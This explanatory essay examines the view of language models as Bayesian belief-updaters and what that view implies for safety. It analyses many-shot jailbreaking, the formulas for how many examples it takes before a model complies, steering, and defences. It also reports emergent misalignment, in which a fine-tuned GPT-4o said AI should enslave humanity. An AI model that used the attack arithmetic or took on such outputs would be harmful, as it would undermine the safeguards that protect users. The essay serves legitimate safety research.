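# Where the picture of language models as rational belief-updaters misleads safety engineering

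## What does it mean to treat a language model as a belief-updater?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far, which is called its context. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Many researchers describe these models as belief-updaters. In this picture, training gives the model a set of expectations, the context serves as evidence, and the model's behaviour shifts the way a belief would under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for learning from evidence. Some of the mathematics behind the picture is solid, some experiments support it, and people who build defences against the misuse of AI systems have started to use it in their reasoning. But the picture includes several claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

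### From next-token prediction to an assistant

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as simply a conditional distribution over the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the tokens before it. Developers produce this distribution by pre-training, in which they run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program samples a token from the trained network's distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats.

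Nearly all current models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. At each position, the network gives every earlier token a score s, turns the scores into weights, and draws in information from each token in proportion to its weight. Token i gets the weight exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), so the weights always sum to one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that text added to a prompt therefore takes weight away from the instructions already there. If all scores were equal, a 20-token instruction would hold 10% of the weight in a context of 200 tokens and 1% in a context of 2,000. A real network can offset this by scoring the instruction higher, so the arithmetic shows only a pressure toward dilution. Each token also draws only on what precedes it, so swapping two paragraphs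 changes which of them the network processes in light of the other.

A base model is a network that has only been pre-trained, and it continues documents. Developers get answers from it by putting the conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and having the network fill in the assistant's turn. In post-training, they adjust the weights again, mostly on such dialogues, to make the responses they prefer more probable. It is largely at this stage that the model learns to refuse requests its developer considers harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway.

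The chat template affects a model's behavior more than one might expect. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer Anthropic, a request for a poem about cats without any chat markers. The model continued the line as if it were part of a programming notebook's metadata. Refusal, however, persists somewhat without the template. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, again without chat markers, it changed the subject every time.

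### Bayes' rule on the scale of odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence E changes them by one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The prior is the probability of H before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

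Suppose that one in every thousand people who write to a help desk is a physician, so the prior odds that a correspondent is a physician are 1 to 999. One correspondent uses ten phrases, each twice as common among physicians as among other people and each independent of the rest. Ten likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, so the posterior odds that she is a physician are 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%. With five such phrases the probability would be about 3%, and with fifteen it would be about 97%.

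The pattern is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add together on that scale. In natural logarithms, the correspondent starts at −6.9 and each phrase adds 0.69. The log-odds rise steadily, but the probability looks flat for a long stretch, rises suddenly, and then looks flat again.

Counter-evidence enters the same calculation. A phrase half as common among physicians has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and cancels one of the ten. A remark that physicians and other people make equally often has a ratio of 1, so even a thousand pages of such remarks leave the probability unchanged. The order of the phrases doesn't matter, because the ratios are multiplied. If the correspondent forwards one message ten times, it counts only once, because the copies aren't independent evidence.

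### Why a text predictor would infer hidden causes

The training objective gives a reason to expect a language model to follow Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. Suppose each training text comes from a source that is picked at random and never labelled. The distribution of all texts is then a mixture of the sources' distributions. Training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what came next. On average, the network's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the network's own distribution, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The perfect predictor is therefore the mixture itself. By the rules of probability,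 the mixture predicts the next token by averaging the sources' predictions, with each source weighted by its posterior probability given the text so far.

For example, suppose a network is trained on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor follows Laplace's rule of succession: after 8 heads in 10 tosses, it gives a probability of 9/12, or 75%, that the next toss is heads. A network that learns to predict these sequences well has to approximate that rule, and in doing so it infers the coin's bias without any change to its weights.

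Genewein and colleagues say the argument holds only if the network is expressive enough, training converges, and the inputs resemble the training data. The last condition matters most for security. The loss is an average over training text, so a kind of input that never occurs there doesn't affect it, and the argument doesn't establish how the network will respond to such input. In their experiments, tuned prefixes made of numerical vectors that correspond to no token steered trained networks better than the best sequence of real tokens of the same length. Such prefixes even made untrained transformers predict well, although an untrained network has no learned posterior to shift. In the picture's defence, Genewein and colleagues add that models should come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

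Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already applied this kind of reasoning to in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Shown that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On their account the model infers a latent concept, here the habit that biographies have of passing from a name to a nationality. With x for the prompt, y for the output and c for the concept, they write:

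p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

(They use an integral, which covers a continuum of concepts.) A shorter version has become common, for instance in Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

The longer formula holds for any joint distribution over concepts, prompts and outputs, so it rules nothing out by itself. The shorter one assumes that the prompt affects the output only through the concept. This assumption is often false. For example, the concept "name, then nationality" does not determine whether the answer is "Polish" or "Indian", which depends on the name in the prompt. The simplification does little harm when c is a character and y is the yes or no that the character would give to a known question. For prompts in general, it leaves out every way that text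 can change an output without changing the inferred concept.

Xie and colleagues' theorem requires several assumptions beyond the identity. They assume that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that steps between unobserved states and emits a token at each step, with the document's latent concept setting the probabilities of the steps. They also assume that the network matches the resulting distribution exactly. The prompt must consist of independent examples of one shared concept, separated by a neutral delimiter and followed by the test question. The training data must have contained that concept, and the examples must begin roughly as training text would continue after a delimiter. The concept must also be distinguishable, meaning that each example provides enough evidence against any rival concept to outweigh the error from the unnatural joins between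 examples. Under these assumptions, the average log-likelihood ratio of each rival against the true concept converges to a negative number r, so the rival's relative weight after n examples behaves like exp(n·r) and vanishes as n grows. In the limit of infinitely many examples, the model's most probable answer is the correct one.

This theorem concerns the top answer to a well-formed prompt, in the limit of infinitely many examples. It gives no probability for what happens after ten examples. It also doesn't cover prompts that mix concepts, contain a concept foreign to the training data, or aren't sets of examples, and an attacker's prompt will often be one of these. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) improves on the infinite limit with results for finite amounts of data, but any such proof still needs assumptions about where prompts come from.

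Simulations by Xie and colleagues show how much the theory depends on its assumptions. They trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when the prompts used concepts from outside the five, and reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, predicted the artificial text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. Given the same kind of prompt, the transformer got 81% right and the LSTM 96%. If the training distribution alone determined how a network responds to a prompt, two networks that fit it equally well should have performed alike.

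Writers who build on the result sometimes drop its conditions. Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that a language model, given some examples, "implicitly computes the posterior". Their proof applies Bayes' theorem and the independence of the examples. It establishes what the posterior is, but not that a given network computes it, because the proof doesn't refer to the network.

### From latent concepts to personas

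A latent concept can be a task, a topic, a language or a person, and the last of these matters most for safety. Andreas proposed that a model, when predicting text, infers the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author, and that these inferred traits then shape what the model writes next.

He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and a third believe everything in both. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unlabelled articles and could then identify the type of author from its internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. An ideal reasoner would also be 98% accurate, if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap. It would err only when an author who believes everything happens to draw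 all five propositions from one set, which occurs in 1 of 16 such authors' articles, or about 2% of all articles. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-type authors, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas wrote that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors who disagree to have beliefs as a whole; the beliefs belong to the authors it represents. Marks and colleagues credit the ideas behind their own model to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both wrote in 2022. This line of work shares the idea that the network resembles a simulator, which can run many characters but is none of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) turned this idea into a safety proposal, which was to get useful behaviour from a predictor by carefully choosing what to condition it on.

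The persona selection model is the most developed statement of this view so far. A persona is a character, with traits that shape what it says. *The persona selection model*, the forum version of the text, claims that pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, and that post-training updates this distribution by treating each training episode as evidence about one character, the Assistant. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given the trained response gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, and the context of a conversation conditions it further. To predict what the system will do, one asks what the Assistant would do. On this view, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, provides overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

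Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains all of a system's behaviour, that it is the same in every context, or that the network simulates it well. These disclaimers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If researchers can always attribute a failed prediction to poor simulation, they need an independent way to tell poor simulation from a wrong theory.

### Three claims under one name

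The most modest claim is that the frequencies of a model's outputs in a given context match those implied by a posterior over latent concepts. Researchers can test this behavioural claim by varying the evidence in the prompt and counting the outputs. The claim doesn't specify what mechanism produces them. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* notes that other researchers describe the same adaptation to the prompt as something like gradient descent inside the network. Both descriptions could fit the same output counts.

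A separate claim, about coherence, is that the probabilities a model states obey the rules of probability and move by the right likelihood ratio when it sees new evidence. For example, a model might be asked how likely a drug is to work, shown a trial, and asked again. Coherence does not follow from the claim about behaviour, though people tend to assume it does. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes about probability wherever its context called for an ordinary human author, so in those contexts good updating over authors would lead to bad stated probabilities. Wu (2026) gives a philosophical version of this caution in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, arguing that correct posterior predictions do not by themselves establish that the predictor believes anything.

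The claim about training is that fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) acts like conditioning the pre-trained predictor on the new examples. Marks and colleagues call this view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", and *Conditioning Predictive Models* had earlier found it "quite unclear" which methods of fine-tuning qualify. One problem is that training can teach a network things that no hypothesis in the prior contained, such as the special syntax Claude uses to call software tools, which is Marks and colleagues' own example. The claim about behaviour doesn't depend on the claim about training, because post-training could be nothing like Bayesian updating and still produce a network that responds to its context as a Bayesian would, with whatever prior it ended up with. A result about how training data shapes character is therefore poor evidence about how a network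 will respond to a strange prompt.

### What the picture offers a safety engineer

The picture is attractive because it turns a vague worry into a calculation. Suppose the hypothesis in the earlier example is that the Assistant is a character who helps with anything, with prior odds of 1 to 999, and each example of compliance in the prompt has a likelihood ratio of 2. An engineer who wants to keep that character's probability below 1% can allow three examples. Each further example needs an example of refusal of equal strength to offset it. In this picture, the dangerous inputs are those that the bad character would be much more likely to produce than the good one, and the defender can calculate how much counter-evidence makes them safe.

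Bigelow and colleagues show that adding up log-odds can predict a language model's behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, prompts of up to 128 examples that pushed it towards five unusual personas. They then fitted a statistical model to its answers, in which each example adds to the log-odds, with later examples counting for less. On data held out from the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and the fitted model located the point at which behaviour suddenly flips.

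Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, develop the idea furthest in theory. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where the ill-behaved one has prior weight α and each sentence typical of it adds at least β, on average, to its log-odds. They prove that some prompt of about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved component's. This is the same calculation as in the help-desk example, with log 1/α as the prior log-odds to overcome and β as the amount each sentence contributes. For one behaviour in Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated β at about 20, using fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the components. At that rate, reducing α a thousandfold lengthens the prompt by only a third of a sentence. A protective instruction at the start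 of the context raises the bound only in proportion to its length, and in their experiment it delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. They also found β five times larger in the post-trained model than in the base model, and conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail "in theory", because better-aligned models have a longer bound. The theorem is too weak to support this, since it shows only that a prompt of a certain length is enough, not that a shorter one would fail. To rule out shorter prompts, an engineer has to assume that text affects the model only as evidence, and that each sentence can supply only a limited amount. Adversarial suffixes are unreadable strings, found by automated search, that undo refusals. They can fit on a single line, and Marks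 and colleagues themselves doubt that a model treats such a string as a sign of a more compliant Assistant.

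## How well does the picture predict attacks that pile up examples?

Many-shot jailbreaking is the best case for the belief-updater picture because the examples that fill the prompt look like evidence, and an experimenter can count them. If a model treats each example as a clue to the character it is playing, its rate of harmful answers should follow a curve derived from Bayes' rule. An engineer could measure the curve on short prompts and use it to predict the rate on long ones. Several groups have measured such curves since 2024, and two have fitted Bayesian formulas to them.

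### The power law of 2024

During 2023, the longest context of any public model grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) investigated what attackers could do with the extra room. They gave models prompts full of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new question, and varied the number of exchanges. In separate sets of tests, the assistant helped with malicious requests, gave answers typical of a malevolent personality, or produced insults. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For malicious requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. In a comparison of five models, including GPT-4, about 128 examples were enough to make all of them give the malevolent answers.

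One formula described the trend in all these tests:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + F

The left side is the average surprise of the harmful response (the negative logarithm of its probability), which falls as the attack gets stronger. C sets the starting surprise, α sets how fast it falls, and F is its floor. When F is zero, the formula plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. For example, if C is 8 and α is 0.5, the harmful response has a typical probability of 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16 and 37% after 64.

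Trivia, logic questions and other tasks unrelated to safety also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack exploits the same in-context learning that makes examples useful. The effect of the examples' subject also fits the belief-updater picture. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. A rational reasoner would respond this way, because examples on one topic fit a character who complies only on that topic as well as one who complies on every topic, while varied examples count against all such narrow hypotheses. Finally, larger models had larger exponents, which is expected if larger networks come closer to the ideal predictor, but also under other accounts of in-context learning.

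Anil and colleagues then measured how post-training changed the line. Supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers written in advance) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers) both raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. The same happened when they trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Because the intercept is a logarithm, raising it by one multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by exp(1/α), which is about 7 when α is 0.5. They concluded that such training increases the number of examples an attack needs, which may be enough to protect a model with a short context, but does not stop attacks of every length.

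Newer models may resist many-shot prompting better. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) classes it as a fixed-template attack and says that many such attacks no longer work on the leading models. This is consistent with the belief-updater picture, since training could have made the harmful character less probable at the outset or made each example count for less.

### A curve derived from Bayes' rule

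The power law's constants only describe a line on a graph, but *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives an alternative curve whose constants correspond to things a model might believe.

They suppose that the examples come from one of several tasks, which play the role of latent concepts. Task m has a prior probability ρ_m, and it gives each example the probability P_m. If the examples are independent once the task is known, task m gives n of them the probability P_m^n. Bayes' rule then makes the posterior probability of task m

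ρ_m·P_m^n / Σ_k ρ_k·P_k^n

To predict the next example, the model averages the tasks' predictions with these weights, which puts one more factor of P_m into the numerator:

p(next example | n examples) = Σ_m ρ_m·P_m^(n+1) / Σ_m ρ_m·P_m^n

The proof treats examples as identical. Real ones contain many tokens and vary in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues replace n with K·n, where K, which they call efficiency, is a constant fitted to the data.

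The role of each constant is easiest to see with two tasks, a harmful one (+) and a harmless one (−). The log-odds of the harmful task are then

log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K·n·log(P₊/P₋)

As in the help-desk calculation, we start with a prior, and each example adds a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999, a malevolent character gives the malevolent answer to a question 90% of the time, and an ordinary character gives it 9% of the time. Each example then has a likelihood ratio of 10. With K equal to 1, the probability of a malevolent answer starts at about 9% and reaches 50% after three examples and 90% after six. With K equal to 0.1, reaching the same probabilities takes ten times as many examples.

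The law rules out much less when K is free to vary. Without K, the two ends of the curve determine how steep the middle must be. A curve that starts at 9% and levels off at 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 10, which implies a very fast climb. That would be a demanding test of whether a network updates as an ideal reasoner would. With K free, the steepness can be anything. When Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, K came out between 0.03 and 0.07 on three tests of malevolent personality, so each example moved the model by 3 to 7% of what the law without K would require.

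### How well the curve fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small networks that they trained on the kind of artificial text Xie and colleagues invented, where the experimenter knows the true tasks and their priors. They compared it with the power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples. They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between predicted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. The table also gives the average error on seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

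| Curve | Artificial text, fitted to the whole curve | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

When the curves are fitted to all the data, the Bayesian law does no better than the logistic one, which isn't based on a theory of belief. It does better at extrapolation, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. An engineer would care most about this result, because predicting the effect of long attacks from short ones requires extrapolation. But when Arora and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 10% of the data, the power law predicted the rest better for three of the five sizes of network. The Bayesian law in the table is also a simplified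 version, in which each task gives the same probability to the examples of every other task. The version closest to the theorem has almost twice as many constants, and it extrapolated worse than any rival, with an error of 0.182. The simplified law's advantage is therefore probably due in part to the simplification rather than to Bayes' rule.

On the real models, most differences between the curves were too small to be statistically significant. The averages also combine tests with very different errors. For yes-or-no personality questions, the Bayesian law's error on the largest Llama model was between 0.8% and 1.5% of the average probability. For harmful requests, where Arora and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed compliant opening, the error on the same model was 35%, and on one Gemma model it was larger than the average probability itself. The rival curves did about as badly.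 So the evidence that any simple curve describes many-shot attacks comes mostly from personality questions, and much less from harmful requests.

### Does post-training change only the prior?

The Bayesian law suggests an explanation for the intercept and slope that Anil and colleagues observed. Post-training might make the harmful character less probable at the start while leaving the model just as able to recognise it from examples. Arora and colleagues tested this by fitting the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The prior of the harmful behaviours fell, but with enough examples their posterior still rose to its maximum. Arora and colleagues concluded that post-training makes harmful behaviour less probable at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

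The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second, because the other constants changed too. On the three personality tests, K fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its earlier value. On harmful requests, K more than doubled, while the probability that the harmful task assigns to its own examples dropped from 0.85 to 0.39. Since K and the likelihood ratio enter the odds only as a product, a fit can raise one, lower the other and still match the data almost as well, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from any single constant, including the prior. The experiment does establish that a long enough prompt still brought the behaviour back.

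In the experiments on artificial text, the outcome depended on the amount and kind of training. Light fine-tuning on one favoured task shifted the prior towards it and left the model's knowledge of the other tasks largely intact. Heavier fine-tuning also eroded that knowledge. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed the networks' knowledge of every task, and with enough of it all four curves fitted badly. Arora and colleagues suggest that real post-training may leave knowledge intact because developers use so little computation for it compared with pre-training.

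Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, later flattened the slope by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 dialogues. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper answer. Half of the attacks used invented speaker markers that imitated the model's own. The slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001. When the prompt contained 48 examples of insults, two AI judges rated 3 to 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97 to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. Anil and colleagues, whose team included Panickssery, had warned that blocking the attack might damage useful in-context learning, but the fine-tuned model still learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before.

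Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the invented markers, but attack length may also be part of the explanation. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48, so the model was never tested on a longer attack than it had seen in training. Anil and colleagues had trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. On one set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery found that the slope shrank but did not reach zero, and they estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, four times what the model's context can hold.

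The belief-updater picture is compatible with a flat slope. A reader who knows that a dialogue is invented learns nothing from it about how the real assistant behaves, so each example has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the picture then gives no reason to expect post-training to change only the prior. That finding came from particular training methods, so an engineer should measure both the prior and the slope again whenever the method changes.

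### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues, whose fit to five unusual personas in Llama 3.1 8B was discussed earlier, added a second way of changing behaviour to the calculation, called activation steering. Experimenters leave the prompt and the weights alone and change the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs. They first record the activations at one layer for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as answers that match a persona and answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, d. Adding m·d to the activations pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

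Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a persona are a linear function of the activations. Adding m·d to the activations then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule adds the evidence to a prior that doesn't depend on it, so a shift that is the same for every prompt acts as a change of prior. Calling it a change of prior is partly a convention, since an extra piece of evidence of constant strength would have the same effect on the sum. The testable prediction is that the effects of steering and examples on the log-odds should add up without interacting.

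For the examples, they start from simple counting. Each example matches the persona and contradicts its opposite, so N examples should contribute evidence in proportion to N. Earlier measurements had shown diminishing returns, however. To match them, Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law and assume that the contribution of the n-th example shrinks as n^(−α). Adding up N such contributions gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). The full model, in the version of March 2026, is

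log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds without steering and γ is the strength of the evidence. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)).

The additivity held over a limited range. Steering Llama 3.1 8B shifted the curve for examples left or right, as the formula requires, for values of m between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples. Steering worked at only one or a few layers in the models that responded to it, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

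### Where behaviour flips

The persona becomes more likely than not when its log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For a model without steering (m = 0), with b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, N* is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. If the developer trains the model harder against the persona and lowers b to −9, the prior odds fall twentyfold, but N* rises only to (9/1.5)² = 36.

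| Examples | Probability of the persona, b = −6 | Probability of the persona, b = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 36 | 95% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 95% |

An attacker with a long context needs only 20 more examples in the second case than in the first. The improvement looks decisive to a tester who tries only prompts without examples, because the persona appears once in 400 answers in the first case and once in 8,000 in the second. The developer would need a b of −24, or prior odds of 1 to 26 billion, to raise the crossover to 256 examples by lowering the prior alone. Nobody could verify such odds by counting answers, although an engineer with access to the model's probabilities could estimate them.

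Weakening the evidence is more effective. If γ falls from 1.5 to 0.75 while b stays at −6, the crossover moves from 16 to 64, and as γ approaches zero it moves beyond any context length. The dispute about the slope therefore matters a great deal in practice. Steering changes the crossover in the same way as training that acts on the prior. A push of −3 on the log-odds turns the first column of probabilities into the second.

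The numbers in this example are invented, but Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on real models. The correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier is for Llama 3.1 8B, at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted and observed crossover points for that model correlated at 0.97. For Gemma 2 9B both correlations were 0.97, and for Qwen 2.5 7B they were 0.98 and 0.91. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which took up the personas after only a few examples, the probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula also worked on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news (0.96). It did less well on traits the models already displayed without examples, such as an interest in science (0.87).

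### From a good fit to a mechanism

This is a remarkable record for a formula with four constants, and it is stronger evidence for the behavioural claim than the theorems are. Part of it comes from how Bigelow and colleagues set up the test. They held out steering strengths, three neighbouring ones at a time, but never numbers of examples, so the formula was fitted to data from every prompt length from 0 to 128, at slightly different strengths. The correlation shows that the formula fills gaps between measured strengths very well, but not whether a fit to prompts of up to 32 examples would have predicted the crossover at 100, which is the forecast a safety team would want. Arora and colleagues did run a test of that sort, on artificial text, but their advantage over the power law in that test was fragile.

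The choice of measure also makes the fits look better than they are. Both groups compared ordinary probabilities, so a formula that predicts 0.1% when the true figure is 1% is barely penalized. For a dangerous request, a tenfold error at that level could determine whether a system is fit to release. High correlations are also easier to get when much of the data lies on the flat stretches near 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues noticed long flat stretches in their data and gave them less weight in the fit. Anil and colleagues avoided the problem with small probabilities by using logarithms, which show changes even when an attack almost never succeeds.

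Averaging can also hide how the model behaves in individual conversations. Each data point in Bigelow and colleagues' fit is a mean over 100 random sets of examples, and they report that the formula describes these means better than it describes the raw data. The average would look much the same whether the model shifted gradually in every conversation, as a reasoner gathering evidence would, or switched abruptly in each, after 5 examples in one and after 40 in another. But an attacker needs to succeed in only one conversation, and at a length where the average success rate is 5%, some prompts may already succeed half the time.

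The discount on evidence is the weakest point in the argument from fit to mechanism. Bayes' rule with independent examples requires α to be 0, and with α at 0.5 the sixteenth example adds only about an eighth as much as the first. The discount is defensible because similar examples are worth less, like the message that the help-desk correspondent forwards ten times. A reasoner who discounted for that reason would discount near-copies heavily and varied examples lightly. But α is a single constant fitted to each model and persona, so the experiments don't show whether the discount depends on how similar the examples are. If the discount can take any shape, the formula can fit any curve that rises from a low probability to a high one. Arora and colleagues say that, since other curves fit equally well, they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Proving it would require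 a standard for evidence that doesn't come from the fit itself.

The formula also includes only two hypotheses, the persona and its opposite, and the examples in the main tests all support the persona. A real prompt may suggest several characters or contain long stretches of harmless filler, and such filler can also change a model's answers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe the same attack without referring to hypotheses. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B a fixed harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations. As the number of examples grew, the question's activations moved away from the region typical of harmful questions and towards the region typical of harmless ones. In their account, the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, each nudging the network's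 effective weights in the direction that real training on it would. Their mathematics, a first-order approximation, leaves a gap because it averages the shift over the examples. A hundred similar examples would therefore move the model no further than one, unless the step size grows with their number. A steady drift of activations would also be expected under Bigelow and colleagues' linear assumption, so observing the drift doesn't favour either account.

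The two accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about counter-evidence. If every example counts the same, a handful of refusals should do little against a long attack. Anil and colleagues found this when they put examples of refusals before an attack with 205 examples, whose success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Chen and colleagues put a single refusal at the end of the prompt, after the harmful question, and report that it substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks on small open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute this to the concentrated effect of safety training, which gives one refusal much more influence than one harmful example. Bayes' rule allows unequal weights, and a refusal might be very strong evidence against a character who never refuses. But then it should also have been strong evidence at the start of the prompt. The two experiments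 used different models and different examples, so the comparison is loose. A defender of the picture could also say that characters change during a text and that the latest evidence should count most, but that gives up the simple sum on which the crossover calculation depends.

Anil and colleagues had an even simpler defence. A written warning against being jailbroken, placed before and after the same 205 examples, cut the attack's success rate to 2%. The warning contains no examples, so a formula that counts examples has no term for it. An engineer who relied on the crossover alone would have looked for hundreds of refusals to balance the attack and missed this defence.

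## What does the picture get right about training and character?

Many-shot prompts change what a model does in one conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later conversation, and here the belief-updater picture makes a bolder prediction. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues suggest asking, of any training example, what sort of character would give this reply to this request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations that have nothing to do with the example. For two candidate characters, A and B, the odds change as follows:

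posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × P(reply | request, A) / P(reply | request, B)

How likely a good or bad character is to give a reply depends on the request, so the same reply can be strong evidence of bad character after one request and no evidence after another. Researchers can therefore test two predictions, that a narrow bad habit will spread to unrelated subjects and that it will spread much less if users in the training data ask for it.

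### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies containing security holes that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a press summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, against 0% for the original. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They had picked questions likely to bring out such answers, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary conversation.

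A belief-updater that sees someone secretly plant security holes would infer that this person is more likely than others to wish harm in general. The same reasoning applies to harmless traits. *The persona selection model* cites a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. This fits the picture, since a plausible wrong answer looks more like deceit than an absurd one, which could be a joke. Models trained on absurd advice did give more satirical answers.

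### Asking for the bad behaviour

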